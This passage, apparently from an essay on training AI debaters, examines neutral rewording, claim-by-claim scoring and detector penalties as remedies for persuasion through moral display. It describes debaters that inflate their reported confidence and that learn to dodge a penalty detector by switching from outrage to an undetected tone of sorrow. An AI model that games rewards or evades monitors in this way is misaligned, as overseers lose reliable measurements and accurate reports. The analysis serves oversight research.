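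In a moral debate, a neutral restatement can also remove part of the argument. If a debater says that passing over the older patient would betray a promise, "betray" is emotive, but the promise is a moral reason. A model that softens the sentence to "would depart from the usual order" deletes that reason. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) suggests this is a real danger. Language models that edited Wikipedia text for neutrality made most of the changes that human editors had made, but they also made many others and tended to add material where the human editors removed it. Readers still preferred the models' versions, so a quick read may not reveal what is missing. Neutral wording also hides honest confidence, since a debater with an overwhelming case will sound much like one with a slight advantage. Letting each debater report its confidence separately would not help, because a debater trained to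 win would always report the maximum.

Before reaching a verdict, judges could instead mark whether each claim is supported and whether the opponent has answered it. Liu and colleagues recommend something like this, citing research on checklists for courtroom judges, but they didn't test it. In their study, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but this may be because careful readers are more likely to mention evidence. Scoring each claim takes longer, and it doesn't settle how much each claim should count, which is what the two sides of the ventilator debate mostly disagree about. If every supported claim earns a point, a debater who makes ten trivial but true claims can beat an opponent who raises one decisive objection. A scoring sheet also covers only what its designers thought of. Baldo and colleagues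 cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly on AI answers even with a shared scoring guide.

The last remedy is to lower the debater's reward whenever a detector finds one of the markers. Baldo and colleagues tested such penalties on verbal habits. Every five training steps, a language model read a sample of answers and could write a new penalty for a habit that the reward seemed to encourage. A second model then checked every answer against the current list of penalties. Most of the penalised habits became rarer, and the trained models scored higher on outside tests of quality, with 3.84 instead of 3.39 for counselling and 60.8 instead of 56.0 for fiction. But when the researchers tried to fix the reward program itself by retraining it on about 15,000 examples of the habits they had found, the counselling model developed mostly different habits.

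A debater could adapt to a penalty on moral display in the same way. Suppose that display adds 5 percentage points to its chance of winning, and that each detection deducts a tenth of a win. The detector catches 80% of open outrage and wrongly flags 10% of plain arguments. Outrage then adds 7 points to the debater's average penalty, which is more than the 5 points it gains. If a tone of quiet sorrow persuades judges equally well but the detector flags it only 20% of the time, the added penalty is 1 point, and the debater gains by switching to it. A larger penalty would deter sorrow too, but it would also punish wrongly flagged plain arguments more heavily and discourage a debater from expressing outrage at something outrageous.

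Once a marker of moral display affects the reward, its count no longer measures display reliably, because the debater may have learned only to avoid the detector. Trainers who penalize these markers therefore need people to rate some debates by hand, and must keep those ratings out of the reward.
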